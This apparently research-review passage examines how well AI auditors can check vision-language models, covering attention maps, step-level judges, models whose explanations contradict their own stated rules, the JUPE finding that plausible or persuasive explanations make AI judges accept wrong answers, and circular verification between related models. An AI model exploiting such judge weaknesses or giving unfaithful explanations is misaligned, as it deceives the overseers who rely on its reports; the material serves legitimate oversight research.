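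The test set had 3,090 items. Of these, 1,000 came from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in the picture, 90 were open-ended questions, and 2,000 were about counting and spatial relations. Correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with entropy and 0.001 with the cluster count. The 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude correlations stronger than about 0.05 in either direction, so the sample was large enough to detect even a weak relation.

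A correlation near zero can hide opposite effects that cancel out. Mann and colleagues looked at 100 of LLaVA's mistakes on POPE, and in about 15 per cent of them the attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In one case it was on a chair, but the model answered that there was no chair. About 22 per cent of correct answers came with scattered attention, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. Mann and colleagues think these patterns explain the near-zero result. But the two measures were just as useless on POPE alone, where every question is about an object, so cancellation between types of question can't be the whole explanation.

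The POPE results use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some of the predictors below are probes, which are small classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal values whether its answer is right. Hidden states are the vectors that pass from one layer to the next.

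| Predictor of a right answer on POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and cluster count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's probability for its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Probe on attention maps from all layers | 0.725 | not reported | not reported |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on hidden states, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

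Mann and colleagues also trained a classifier on 11 summary features of the attention, and it was right only 52 to 55 per cent of the time. The deeper probe did better, at 0.725, because it received the whole map from each of LLaVA's 32 layers instead of summaries. Attention maps therefore contain some information about errors, but nobody could see it by looking at how sharp the maps are.

These numbers are weaker evidence against auditors than they may seem. Entropy and cluster count don't measure location, so a tight focus on the dog gets the same score as a tight focus on an empty patch of sky. An auditor with the photograph would distinguish the two. The attention probe's input included locations but not the photograph, so it had no information about what was at each location. It also had very little training data, with only 1,000 questions from POPE, while its 18,432 inputs required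 nearly 19 million weights in the first layer alone. A better method of reading the same maps might well score above 0.725.

The advantage of hidden states is also uncertain. An appendix table lists 0.620 for a linear probe on LLaVA's last hidden state, 0.725 for the attention probe, and 0.956 for the best layer. The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the gap between 0.620 and 0.956, because the paper elsewhere recommends layer 31 for LLaVA, which is the last of its 32 layers if the count starts at zero. A different kind of probe might explain it, but neither paper says so. If 0.620 were the fair figure for hidden states, LLaVA's attention maps would predict errors better than its hidden states.

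The three models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Mann and colleagues say that attention in larger models may be more closely tied to correctness.

They also found that the attended regions matter. Masking the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They don't report the loss from masking the same number of random patches, which would show how much of the damage comes from hiding those particular regions. Still, a model may need the patches it attends to even if the attention map does not show whether the model will interpret them correctly.

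In one case, Mann and colleagues showed PaliGemma a photograph of a dog on a surfboard, wearing a red collar. Asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma answered "No". Its attention had a single focus, which Mann and colleagues place on the dog, and an entropy of 0.321, among the lowest 15 per cent in the dataset. The hidden-state probe flagged the answer as unreliable, although such focused attention is usually taken as a sign that an answer can be trusted. When the researchers decoded the hidden states of successive layers into words, "Yes" strengthened over the first ten layers but lost that gain by layer 14.

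The entropy of 0.321 is strangely low. By the formula above, it corresponds to an even spread over about 1.4 patches, far too few to cover a dog. Either the figure is on a different scale or nearly all the attention was on a tiny spot, in which case it matters a lot whether that spot was the collar. We can't tell which from the reported numbers, but an auditor with the map and the photograph could check.

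### Heads that steer the description

Averaging over heads may have hidden the most informative part of the attention. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention follows whatever the model is describing. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips of six panels and asked about each panel in turn. For each head, let *A_kk* be the share of attention on panel *k* when the question is about panel *k*. The head's gaze score is the average over the panels:

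$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk}$$

Heads that do not attend to the image score near zero, as do heads that always attend to the same small part of the text. The 100 highest-scoring of the 1,152 heads were called "gaze heads". While the model described a strip from left to right, the gaze heads' attention moved from panel to panel with the text.

Gandikota and Bau then forced the image attention of these 100 heads onto a single panel and asked for the main event of the strip. A language model matched the answers to panels, and the match was the chosen panel 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Redirecting random other heads gave 14.6 per cent, and redirecting every head gave 0.9 per cent because the output turned into junk. On ordinary photographs, steering towards a chosen object succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with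 25.9 per cent for other heads, and it worked less well for small objects.

Jain and Wallace asked whether moving the attention would change the output, and for these heads it clearly does. Whether attention explains anything thus depends on the model and on which heads go into the map. Mann and colleagues found gaze heads in Qwen2-VL-7B too, and redirecting 90 of them succeeded 66.2 per cent of the time. They also tested LLaVA-1.5, which seems to have no comparable set, since its 13-billion-parameter version reached only 39.0 per cent. Gandikota and Bau suspect that gaze heads form when the visual encoder is trained along with the language model, but they haven't tested this in a controlled comparison.

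Mann and colleagues' maps of Qwen2-VL average those 90 heads with nearly 700 others. They also tried using just the heads that contribute most directly to the answer and found little, but these may not be the gaze heads. Nobody seems to have checked whether maps from gaze heads alone predict errors.

A map of the heads that control a description might not reveal a mistake, because reading a region is only one step in the task. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified heads for several steps of a similar task and compared them with the published list of gaze heads. Of its 32 heads for reading the chosen region, 23 were among the top 100 gaze heads. The top 100 also included three of its 18 heads for binding features together or selecting what to read next, about as many as expected by chance, and none of its 16 language heads. If PaliGemma works in a similar way, a map of its gaze heads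 could show that it read the right part of the dog without showing the step that turned "Yes" into "No".

The amount of attention a model gives to an image may be informative even when the location of that attention isn't. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, gave four models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle. Attention to the image peaked when the model named the fruit and fell when it solved the puzzle. Blocking the image at the peak severely degraded the response. Some models then guessed based on what is common in text, and others denied there was anything to see. Strengthening attention to the relevant source at the right moment improved performance. An auditor might therefore treat a visual claim as a possible guess if the model produced it with unusually little attention to the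 image.

Raw attention weights would mislead the auditing model, however. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the first placeholder token receives about 0.3 of the attention although it has no useful content, and they subtract each source's average before comparing.

Maps that combine all heads may also be faithful for some tasks. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) adds up attention over every head and layer to show which parts of a chart a model used for each word. It reports that a deletion test supports the maps' causal faithfulness, which fits the accuracy losses Mann and colleagues found after masking. Attended regions can matter to both right and wrong answers.

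### What the map adds to the image and the answer

Suppose that an auditor sees only the map *M* and returns a verdict *V*. Let *E* stand for whether the answer is wrong. The verdict can depend on the error only through the map, so

$$I(E;V) \le I(E;M)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is a standard result of information theory called the data-processing inequality. It holds for an auditor of any size, so even a strong auditor cannot extract more information than the map contains, though a weak one may extract less. If the same maps occur equally often with right and wrong answers, *I*(*E*;*M*) is zero and no auditor can do better than guess. The attention probe reached 0.725, so the limit for LLaVA on POPE is above zero, but its exact value is unknown.

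An auditor normally receives more than the map. Let *X* be the image with its question and *A* the audited model's answer. The total information about the error then splits into two parts:

$$I(E;X,A,M) = I(E;X,A) + I(E;M \mid X,A)$$

The auditor can get the part about *X* and *A* by answering the question on its own and comparing its answer with the audited model's. The map contributes only the remaining term. If the question has a definite answer, an auditor with flawless vision can tell from the image and the audited model's answer whether that answer is wrong, so the map adds nothing. For example, an auditor that sees the red collar already knows that "No" is wrong.

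Real auditors overlook things, and a map may point them to a detail they would otherwise miss. It may also reassure them, since a tight focus on the dog suggests that PaliGemma examined it properly. So an auditor that catches the collar error may have found it from the image alone, unless it does worse without the map or with a different one.

A map can be more useful for finding where an error arose. In another of Mann and colleagues' cases, LLaVA counted "Four" baseball players in a picture of three, with a probability of 92 per cent. The photograph alone shows that the count is wrong, but the attention formed three separate clusters, which suggests that the model located the three players and went wrong afterwards. A single map gives only a hint, though a useful one for somebody trying to repair the model.

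The argument reaches a different conclusion when we replace *E* with *S*, whether an answer depended on a shortcut. As with the red dot, the image and the answer do not determine *S*, so even an auditor with perfect vision may learn something from the map. Mann and colleagues' correlations don't bear on this use because they concern wrong answers, not the reasons behind right ones.

The red-dot experiment and Adebayo and colleagues' study both tested whether maps expose shortcuts, and their results suggest different answers. Both used image classifiers, so neither can show how well attention maps expose a vision-language model's shortcuts.

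## Checking written explanations against the image

A written explanation is easier to check than a map, because a sentence such as "the animal has whiskers" is either true or false of a photograph. Unlike the red-dot experiment, most research on such checks audits vision-language models. It more often tests whether their answers and explanations are true of the image than whether the explanations are faithful.

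### Splitting a chain of thought into steps

Many vision-language models write a chain of thought, which works towards the answer in steps. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, called the judge, to check these chains one step at a time. The judge first describes the image in detail. It then divides the chain into steps and labels each one "perception" if it refers to the image, or "reasoning" if it works from facts already stated. It also labels each perception step according to whether it is true of the image.

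The model that answered "noon" because of a clock and the position of the sun might give its explanation as a chain of thought with four steps: there is a clock on the building, the shadows show that the sun is at its peak, the sun is at its peak at noon, so it is noon. The judge checks only the first two, which are perception steps, and not the last two, which are reasoning steps. The step about the shadows is false, so this chain's error rate is one in two, or 50 per cent. Uppaal and colleagues compute the rate over a whole dataset.

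Uppaal and colleagues call a true perception step "visually faithful", but the judge checks only whether the step matches the image, not whether the model used it to produce the answer. They acknowledge this problem with a diagram in which the answer comes directly from the model's internal states and the chain of thought is a separate justification. Their error rate cannot distinguish that case from one in which the chain did produce the answer.

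To validate the method, the researchers had ThinkLite-VL, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, answer 300 questions from MMEvalPro, a benchmark that covers mathematics, science and natural images. Two of the paper's authors labelled the steps by hand, and four judge models labelled them too. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly.

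| Judge | Agreement on false perception steps | Agreement on perception steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Uppaal and colleagues treat correlations above 0.6 as acceptable. However, the correlations compare how many steps each rater marked in a chain, not which ones. If an annotator marks the second step as false and the judge marks the fifth, that counts as complete agreement. The version of the measure that the paper names, in its usual form, also ignores a constant difference between raters, so a judge that found one false step too many in every chain would score no lower. The high correlations for perception steps are also less impressive than they look, because longer chains contain more perception steps and any sensible rater would find more of them there.

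False steps were rare, at 0.6 per chain on average, and agreement on them varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 0.82 on questions from MMMU, a set of university-level problems, but only 0.56 on school science questions. The paper doesn't report how well the two annotators agreed with each other, so we can't tell how far 0.69 is from the best a judge could do. Agreement on individual steps would have been more useful for assessing an auditor meant to identify the faulty sentence.

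Asking the judge to describe the image first raised Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement from 0.66 to 0.69. Asking it to justify its labels as well lowered agreement to 0.65. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### What the error rate leaves out

ThinkLite-VL's results on three benchmarks show how loosely grounding and accuracy are related:

| Benchmark | False perception steps | Correct answers |
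|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% |
| MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% |

The judge found the fewest false statements on MMVP, where the audited model gave the most wrong answers. The model may have described the images correctly and then reasoned badly. But MMVP consists of pairs of images that a widely used visual encoder represents almost identically, so the judge may have missed the same details as the audited model.

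The rate also depends on how much a model writes. A chain with one false perception step out of three has an error rate of 33 per cent, and adding three obvious truths about the picture halves it. The rate doesn't count omissions, so the whiskers explanation has an error rate of zero, since the photograph does show whiskers and leaving out the dot isn't counted as an error.

Uppaal and colleagues also used the verdicts to correct chains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged false steps as ThinkLite-VL produced them, and ThinkLite-VL rewrote each flagged step up to three times. On HallusionBench, the share of false steps fell from 22.0 to 7.9 per cent, and accuracy rose from 55.3 to 64.3 per cent. The accuracy gain is good evidence that at least some of the objections were right, because the benchmark's answers don't depend on any judge. (Some of the gain may be Claude's own knowledge of the picture,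 since the request to rewrite specifies what was wrong.)

The fall in false steps is weaker evidence because Claude 4 Sonnet measured it after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repeatedly flagged false steps, until it found none or the attempts ran out. In a separate test, the two models agreed almost perfectly about which steps were false. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector on MMVP, false steps fell from 8.4 to 2.1 per cent, while accuracy fell from 35.0 to 32.0 per cent. MMVP has only 300 questions, so the drop in accuracy may be chance, but removing most of the false steps clearly didn't make the model much more accurate.

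### True statements that did not produce the answer

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, developed a way to detect models that describe an image correctly but then answer on some other basis. They coloured in between 0 and 100 per cent of the object in each black-and-white line drawing. They asked the model what share of an object must be a certain colour for the object to count as that colour, and what colour the object in the image was. The model follows its own rule if it names the colour when the coloured share is at least its stated threshold, and answers "white" when the share is lower.

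The drawings showed objects in their usual colour, such as a red apple, objects in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry, and shapes with no usual colour, such as pentagons. In one case, GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50 per cent, described the apple's pixels as "predominantly white", and answered "red". A step-level judge would have passed that description because it was true. For objects with a strong usual colour, GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its own rule in nearly 60 per cent of cases.

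Nemitz and colleagues found that all five models they tested followed their rules less often for familiar objects than for shapes. Among drawings with similar amounts of visible colour, the gap in rule-following between shapes and objects in their usual colour ranged from 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32 for Qwen3.5-9B. Even when nothing was coloured in, four of the five models named a colour for 15 to 25 per cent of the familiar objects. The models' prior knowledge of familiar objects, such as apples, seems to have interfered with both how they read the picture and how they applied the rule.

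GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tended to overestimate how much of the object was coloured, which could account for some of their rule violations. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated it closely and still broke their rules.

The paper's subtitle contrasts the models with humans, who "follow introspective rules", but this is a generous reading of the human results. The 173 participants who stated a rule gave average thresholds of 60 per cent when asked before the task and 52 per cent when asked after it, yet they began to name the colour at about 33 and 26 per cent, respectively. Their faithfulness to these stated rules fell to about 30 per cent for half-coloured drawings. It stayed above 80 per cent only when Nemitz and colleagues replaced the stated thresholds with ones inferred from the participants' answers. They argue that people try to follow their rules but overestimate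 areas of colour. This is plausible, but the main comparison didn't make the same allowance for the models. There is firmer evidence that people, unlike the models, behaved the same way with apples and pentagons.

An auditor could catch GPT-5-mini's mistake about the apple from the text alone, because the answer contradicts the rule. Most explanations are less definite. If GPT-5-mini had written only that the coloured part of the apple was red, the explanation would have been true and consistent with the answer.

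A stated rule that agrees with the model's answer doesn't prove the explanation is faithful either. When the models stated their threshold with the picture in view, they gave higher thresholds for objects that were more fully coloured. For familiar objects, Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold rose from 30 per cent for uncoloured drawings to over 60 per cent for fully coloured ones. A model that adjusts its rule to each picture cannot be reporting a fixed standard.

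Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, measure consistency without asking for a rule. They estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two. If the red dot contributed heavily to the answer "cat" but the whiskers contributed heavily to the explanation, the model would get a low score. According to Nemitz and colleagues' summary, vision-language models were less consistent than text-only models, and text contributed more than the image when they generated answers. A high score wouldn't show that the explanation is faithful, because the answer and the explanation could both depend on the cat's head even if the explanation mentions whiskers and the answer came from the shape of the ears.

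In *CAuSE* (2025), a judge model ranks explanations of a classifier's output by how well they fit the classifier's LIME attributions. LIME hides parts of an input in many combinations, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each part a weight. This gives the judge some evidence about the classifier itself, which it wouldn't have from the image and text alone. If LIME gave most of the weight to the dot, an explanation that mentioned the dot should rank above one about whiskers. The ranking can't be better than the attributions, and the top explanation may still be unfaithful if the others are worse.

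### A benchmark that changes only the explanation

All these checks assume that the auditor compares the text with the evidence, but the text may also change how the auditor judges the evidence. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* with the benchmark JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), which changes the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same.

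JUPE has 250 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and most of the explanations. In the main set of 180 questions, it got 96 wrong and 84 right. The other 70 questions are easy, and it answered them wrong on purpose. Fourteen vision-language models then judged the answers using the image but no answer key, rating each one "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues count the first two ratings as a rejection.

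Each answer came either alone or with an explanation of 80 to 100 words. A plain justification is written after the answer and explains why it is right. A chain of thought is the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini produced with the answer. The persuasive versions rewrite that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts. The two controls are a vacuous explanation, which uses phrases such as "key visual elements" and "spatial arrangement" without mentioning anything specific, and a mismatched explanation, which is a chain of thought from another question in the same field.

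The table gives averages over the 14 judges for the main set. The last two columns show how much two measures, defined in the next part, change from the condition without an explanation.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in *c* | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
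| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, which was judging its own answers, rejected only 17.7 per cent of the wrong ones. A plain justification lowered the average rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and a chain of thought lowered it by 13.8. Cai and colleagues call this effect plausibility capture, in which a coherent explanation that supports the answer makes a judge more likely to accept it.

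Judges changed even confident verdicts when given an explanation. When a judge had rated an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer with a plausible explanation 36 to 39 per cent of the time, and rated it "definitely correct" 23 per cent of the time. With a vacuous explanation, the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, which gives an idea of how often verdicts change merely because the prompt does.

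### A lower bar, not weaker eyesight

A judge may reject fewer wrong answers because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it has lowered its threshold for accepting any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two causes. It models the judge as scoring each answer by how correct it seems and accepting those that score above the threshold. Right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap.

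If both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, the two rejection rates determine where the bar is and how far apart the groups are. Let *R_w* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *R_r* the share of right answers. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(R_w) + z(R_r)\,]$$

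The discriminability *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When *d′* is 0, the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion *c* is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative value means the judge is biased towards accepting.

For the average rates without an explanation, the calculation is

$$d' = -0.192 - (-0.729) = 0.54, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.192 - 0.729) = -0.46$$

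With a plain justification, it becomes

$$d' = -0.533 - (-1.146) = 0.61, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.533 - 1.146) = -0.84$$

The threshold dropped by 0.38, while *d′* hardly changed. At a *d′* of 0.54, a judge comparing a random right answer with a random wrong one would favour the right one about 65 per cent of the time. At 0.61, the figure is about 67 per cent. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged them, which gives the similar changes in the table.

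The 95 per cent interval for the change in *d′* under plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The starting value was about 0.5, so discrimination could have fallen or risen considerably. The drop in the decision threshold is much more certain, with an interval from −0.50 to −0.29.

On average, the explanations produced no clear gain in *d′*, which would have risen if they had helped the judges, for example by directing them to the right line in a chart. The judges therefore gave the explanations credit without getting much information from them.

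Most of this effect doesn't show up in accuracy. With plain justifications, an average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers, but also about 9 more of the 84 right ones. That is a net loss of three correct verdicts out of 180, so accuracy fell from 58.3 per cent by less than two points. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy even rose, although it rejected fewer wrong answers. An auditor's job is to find faults, so missing twelve more errors is a serious loss, and accepting more right answers doesn't make up for it. How serious the loss is depends on how common errors are in the material being audited.

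### What kind of text moves the bar

The controls rule out the simplest account, that any added text makes judges lenient. Vacuous explanations made the judges slightly stricter, and mismatched ones made them so much stricter that they rejected more than half of the right answers. The judges were told to assess only whether the answer was correct, which an irrelevant explanation does not change. They apparently judged the answer by the quality of its explanation, whether good or bad.

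Three language models rated how persuasive each of the 41 techniques sounded, and their ratings did not correlate with how far each technique lowered the rejection rate. Threats, which were rated highest, lowered it by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information, which was rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4. Screening explanations for manipulative language therefore won't protect an auditor, because an honest-sounding explanation of a wrong answer is just as effective.

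Knowing the right answer gives a judge only limited protection against persuasive explanations for wrong ones. On the 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2 per cent correctly themselves and rejected 84 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers. They rejected only 77 per cent when the wrong answers came with persuasive explanations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 points with persuasive explanations.

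The judges did use the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank ones for 11 judges, discrimination fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. But visual evidence can also make a wrong answer more persuasive than text alone does. In an experiment with everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0 per cent of wrong answers given without an explanation and 57.5 per cent of those given with a plain justification. When a red box also marked the object that the wrong answer named, the rate fell to 50.3 per cent, although the box showed only that the object was in the picture. A saliency map highlights regions in much the same way, so an auditor that receives a map with an explanation may accept wrong answers more often than one that receives the explanation alone. Nobody seems to have tested this with actual maps.

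Two of the 14 judges didn't become more lenient on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7 per cent with a plain justification. Its threshold for accepting an answer rose by the same small amount with plausible and vacuous explanations, so it seems to have responded to the presence of text and hardly at all to its content. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1 to 38.5 per cent because it got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It improved even with vacuous explanations, which contain no information about the picture. On the everyday scenes, Luna rejected slightly fewer wrong answers with explanations (70.8 per cent) than without them (75.0 per cent).

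Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant judge, which may have to do with its reasoning setting. Cai and colleagues set each commercial model to its lowest available level of reasoning, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and none for the GPT models. The open models, which had 2 to 32 billion parameters, were the most easily swayed, with an average drop of about 20 points. Auditors that reason at length might do better than these averages, but JUPE doesn't test the commercial models that way.

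Cai and colleagues tested six open models as judges, with and without requiring them to reason step by step before giving a verdict. They converted the four verdicts into a rating from 0 to 100, on which wrong answers should score low. Without step-by-step reasoning, wrong answers averaged 55.5, and adding plain justifications raised the average to 69.6. With reasoning, the average rose from 61.9 to 73.4. Reasoning reduced the effect of the justifications from 14.1 to 11.5 points, but the judges rated wrong answers higher both with and without justifications.

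### Warning the judge

Cai and colleagues also tested five one-sentence additions to the instructions on ten judges. With the original instructions, the judges rejected 40.2 per cent of wrong answers shown without explanations, but only 24.4 per cent of those shown with persuasive ones. Telling the judges that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, raised that rate by only about one percentage point. Asking them to summarise the explanation first had no effect on average. Telling them to be conservative in accepting answers raised the rate to 30.4 per cent, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5 per cent.

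Applying the same formulas to the averages for these ten judges gives a *c* of −0.50 without explanations, −0.95 with them, and −0.79 with both explanations and the conservative instruction. The corresponding values of *d′* are 0.51, 0.52 and 0.55. The instruction restored about a third of the judges' lost strictness but barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so they rejected more right answers as well. The effect varied widely between models. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 points, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by 1.0.

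The instruction to answer first seems like the best idea of the five, but this was hardly a fair test of it. Under the prompt, the judges could output only the letter of their verdict, so they couldn't write down their own answer first. With reasoning at its lowest setting, probably few of them worked one out.

### From correctness to faithfulness

JUPE measures judgments of correctness. No judge had to decide whether an explanation was faithful, and Cai and colleagues didn't establish what had produced GPT-5.4 mini's answers. They came closest to testing faithfulness when they told five judges to also consider visual grounding and explanation quality on 100 questions, though the judges still ruled on correctness. In that test, plain justifications lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points, compared with 12.8 under the usual instructions.

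An auditor of faithfulness may be at least as vulnerable, though this is a guess. A judge of correctness can always check an answer against the picture, but an explanation can be unfaithful even when everything it says about the picture is true. If the auditor has no other evidence about the audited model, it can judge the explanation only by how plausible it sounds.

### Making the judge look first

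If explanations make the judge more lenient because it relies on the text, one remedy is to have it describe the image before it evaluates any claims. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) built such a judge in *MJ1*. It decides which of two responses to the same request is better, where either response may contain text and images. The design draws on earlier findings that a model's attention to the image declines as its output gets longer. A judge that reasons at length before scoring therefore gives its score when the image influences it least.

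MJ1 writes its assessment in five stages:

1. It describes what the images in the request and in both responses show.
2. It breaks each response down into separate claims.
3. It checks each claim against its own description and marks it 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not.
4. It evaluates both responses by the criteria for the task.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed.

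Suppose a response includes the claim that the dog on the surfboard has no collar. If the judge has already written "a dog with a red collar" in its description of the image, the claim gets a 0. If the description doesn't mention the collar, the claim can't be checked against it, so the method depends on a thorough description.

Kumar and colleagues tested the sequence by itself by giving it as a prompt to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which had no special training for it. Compared with a prompt that left the reasoning open, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 66.2 per cent on 500 comparisons of edited images and from 53.4 to 55.1 per cent on 500 comparisons that required visual reasoning. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Chance alone can shift each of these figures by about two points, so the gain for edited images is suggestive, but the gain for visual reasoning is too small to distinguish from chance.

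Kumar and colleagues then trained the model, first on examples of such assessments and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for using the right format, choosing the response marked as better, and being consistent. To test consistency, a program swapped the two responses and the passages about them, had the model write the last two stages again, and checked whether its preference switched too. A judge that favours whichever response comes first fails this test. Before the consistency reward was added, the model chose the first response about twice as often as the second, and afterwards it chose the two almost equally often.

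The trained judge agreed with the benchmark's preferences in 77.0 per cent of 4,000 comparisons on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Kumar and colleagues report 70 to 76 per cent for frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The judge's result is strong for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Both the training and the order of the stages contributed to this result, and newer models have since replaced the ones the judge beat.

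Another experiment tested whether the verdicts depend on the images. The untrained model, using the five stages, received the right images, images from other comparisons, or a grey square. With wrong or missing images, its accuracy was close to chance. Its consistency was lowest with images from other comparisons, probably because it described the wrong scene correctly and then found that the claims didn't fit. Kumar and colleagues concede that a model could still produce coherent assessments that switch correctly without depending on the image, though they consider this difficult.

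MJ1 might resist plausible explanations better than the judges in JUPE, but there seem to be no published results for it on that benchmark. MJ1 also chooses between two responses, so leniency towards both doesn't change which one wins, whereas an auditor usually has one answer and must decide whether to accept it.

The sequence also has a weakness, because MJ1 receives both responses before it describes the images, so a confident false claim could influence the description meant to expose it. Uppaal and colleagues also ask for a description first, and the same problem arises if the chain of thought is already in the prompt. It would be safer to give the auditor only the image and the question, save its description and answer, and then show it the audited model's explanation. The explanation could still influence the auditor's verdict, but anyone could compare that verdict with the saved description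 and answer.

The red-dot model would pass even this procedure, because an auditor that had written down both the whiskers and the dot still couldn't determine which one the answer depended on.

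## Shared errors and circular verification

Describing the image first keeps the audited model's text from influencing the auditor, but it does not prevent the auditor's own mistakes. If the auditor also misses the dog's red collar, its description will omit the collar and support the wrong answer "No". This is circular verification, in which a check's result depends on the same assumptions or errors as the thing it checks. It can enter an audit in three ways.

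In the simplest case, both models misread the image in the same way. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, give an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro described a pile of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. They had 12 vision-language models, including Gemini, score the caption from 0 to 1. Most gave it a lower score than they usually gave, but Gemini gave it 1.000. Gemini may have mistaken the wood for beehives again, or it may favour its own wording.

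An auditor can also approve an attention map because it would have relied on the same region itself. Suppose a model and its auditor both recognise boats by the surrounding water. A map that highlights the water will then look sensible to the auditor, although a person might object. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared models' descriptions of scenes with people's and suggests that current models sometimes rely on different image regions than people do. If the auditor and the audited model share these habits, the auditor could approve maps that a person would question.

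Finally, the evidence that the auditor is reliable may itself be circular. RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, takes some of its reference labels from cases where GPT-4o and Claude agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided the benchmark because it would have graded judges against labels from related models. Agreement with human raters is no better evidence if the raters and the auditor both approve whatever sounds right.

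These cases support a general objection to auditing one model with another. The auditor's approval adds evidence only if the two models' errors are sufficiently independent. But vision-language models are trained on similar data with similar methods, and often have similar image encoders, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Agreement between them would then be weak evidence that either is right.

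### How many errors get through

Suppose the auditor answers every question on its own and accepts the audited model's answer whenever the two match. It misses an error only if it is wrong as well and gives the same wrong answer:

$$\text{miss rate} = P(\text{auditor wrong} \mid \text{model wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

If a model answers 200 four-option questions incorrectly, an auditor that is right 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the model's, will get about 40 of them wrong too. If the auditor picks among the three wrong options at random, it will give the same answer as the model on about a third of those 40, and so miss about 13 errors.

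Now suppose the questions that mislead the audited model also tend to mislead the auditor. If the auditor gets half of those 200 questions wrong, and chooses the same wrong option as the audited model in 60 per cent of those cases, it misses 200 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 60 errors.

Both auditors could have the same accuracy overall. If the 200 errors come from a test of 1,000 questions, and both auditors answer 800 of the 1,000 correctly, the results are as follows:

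| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
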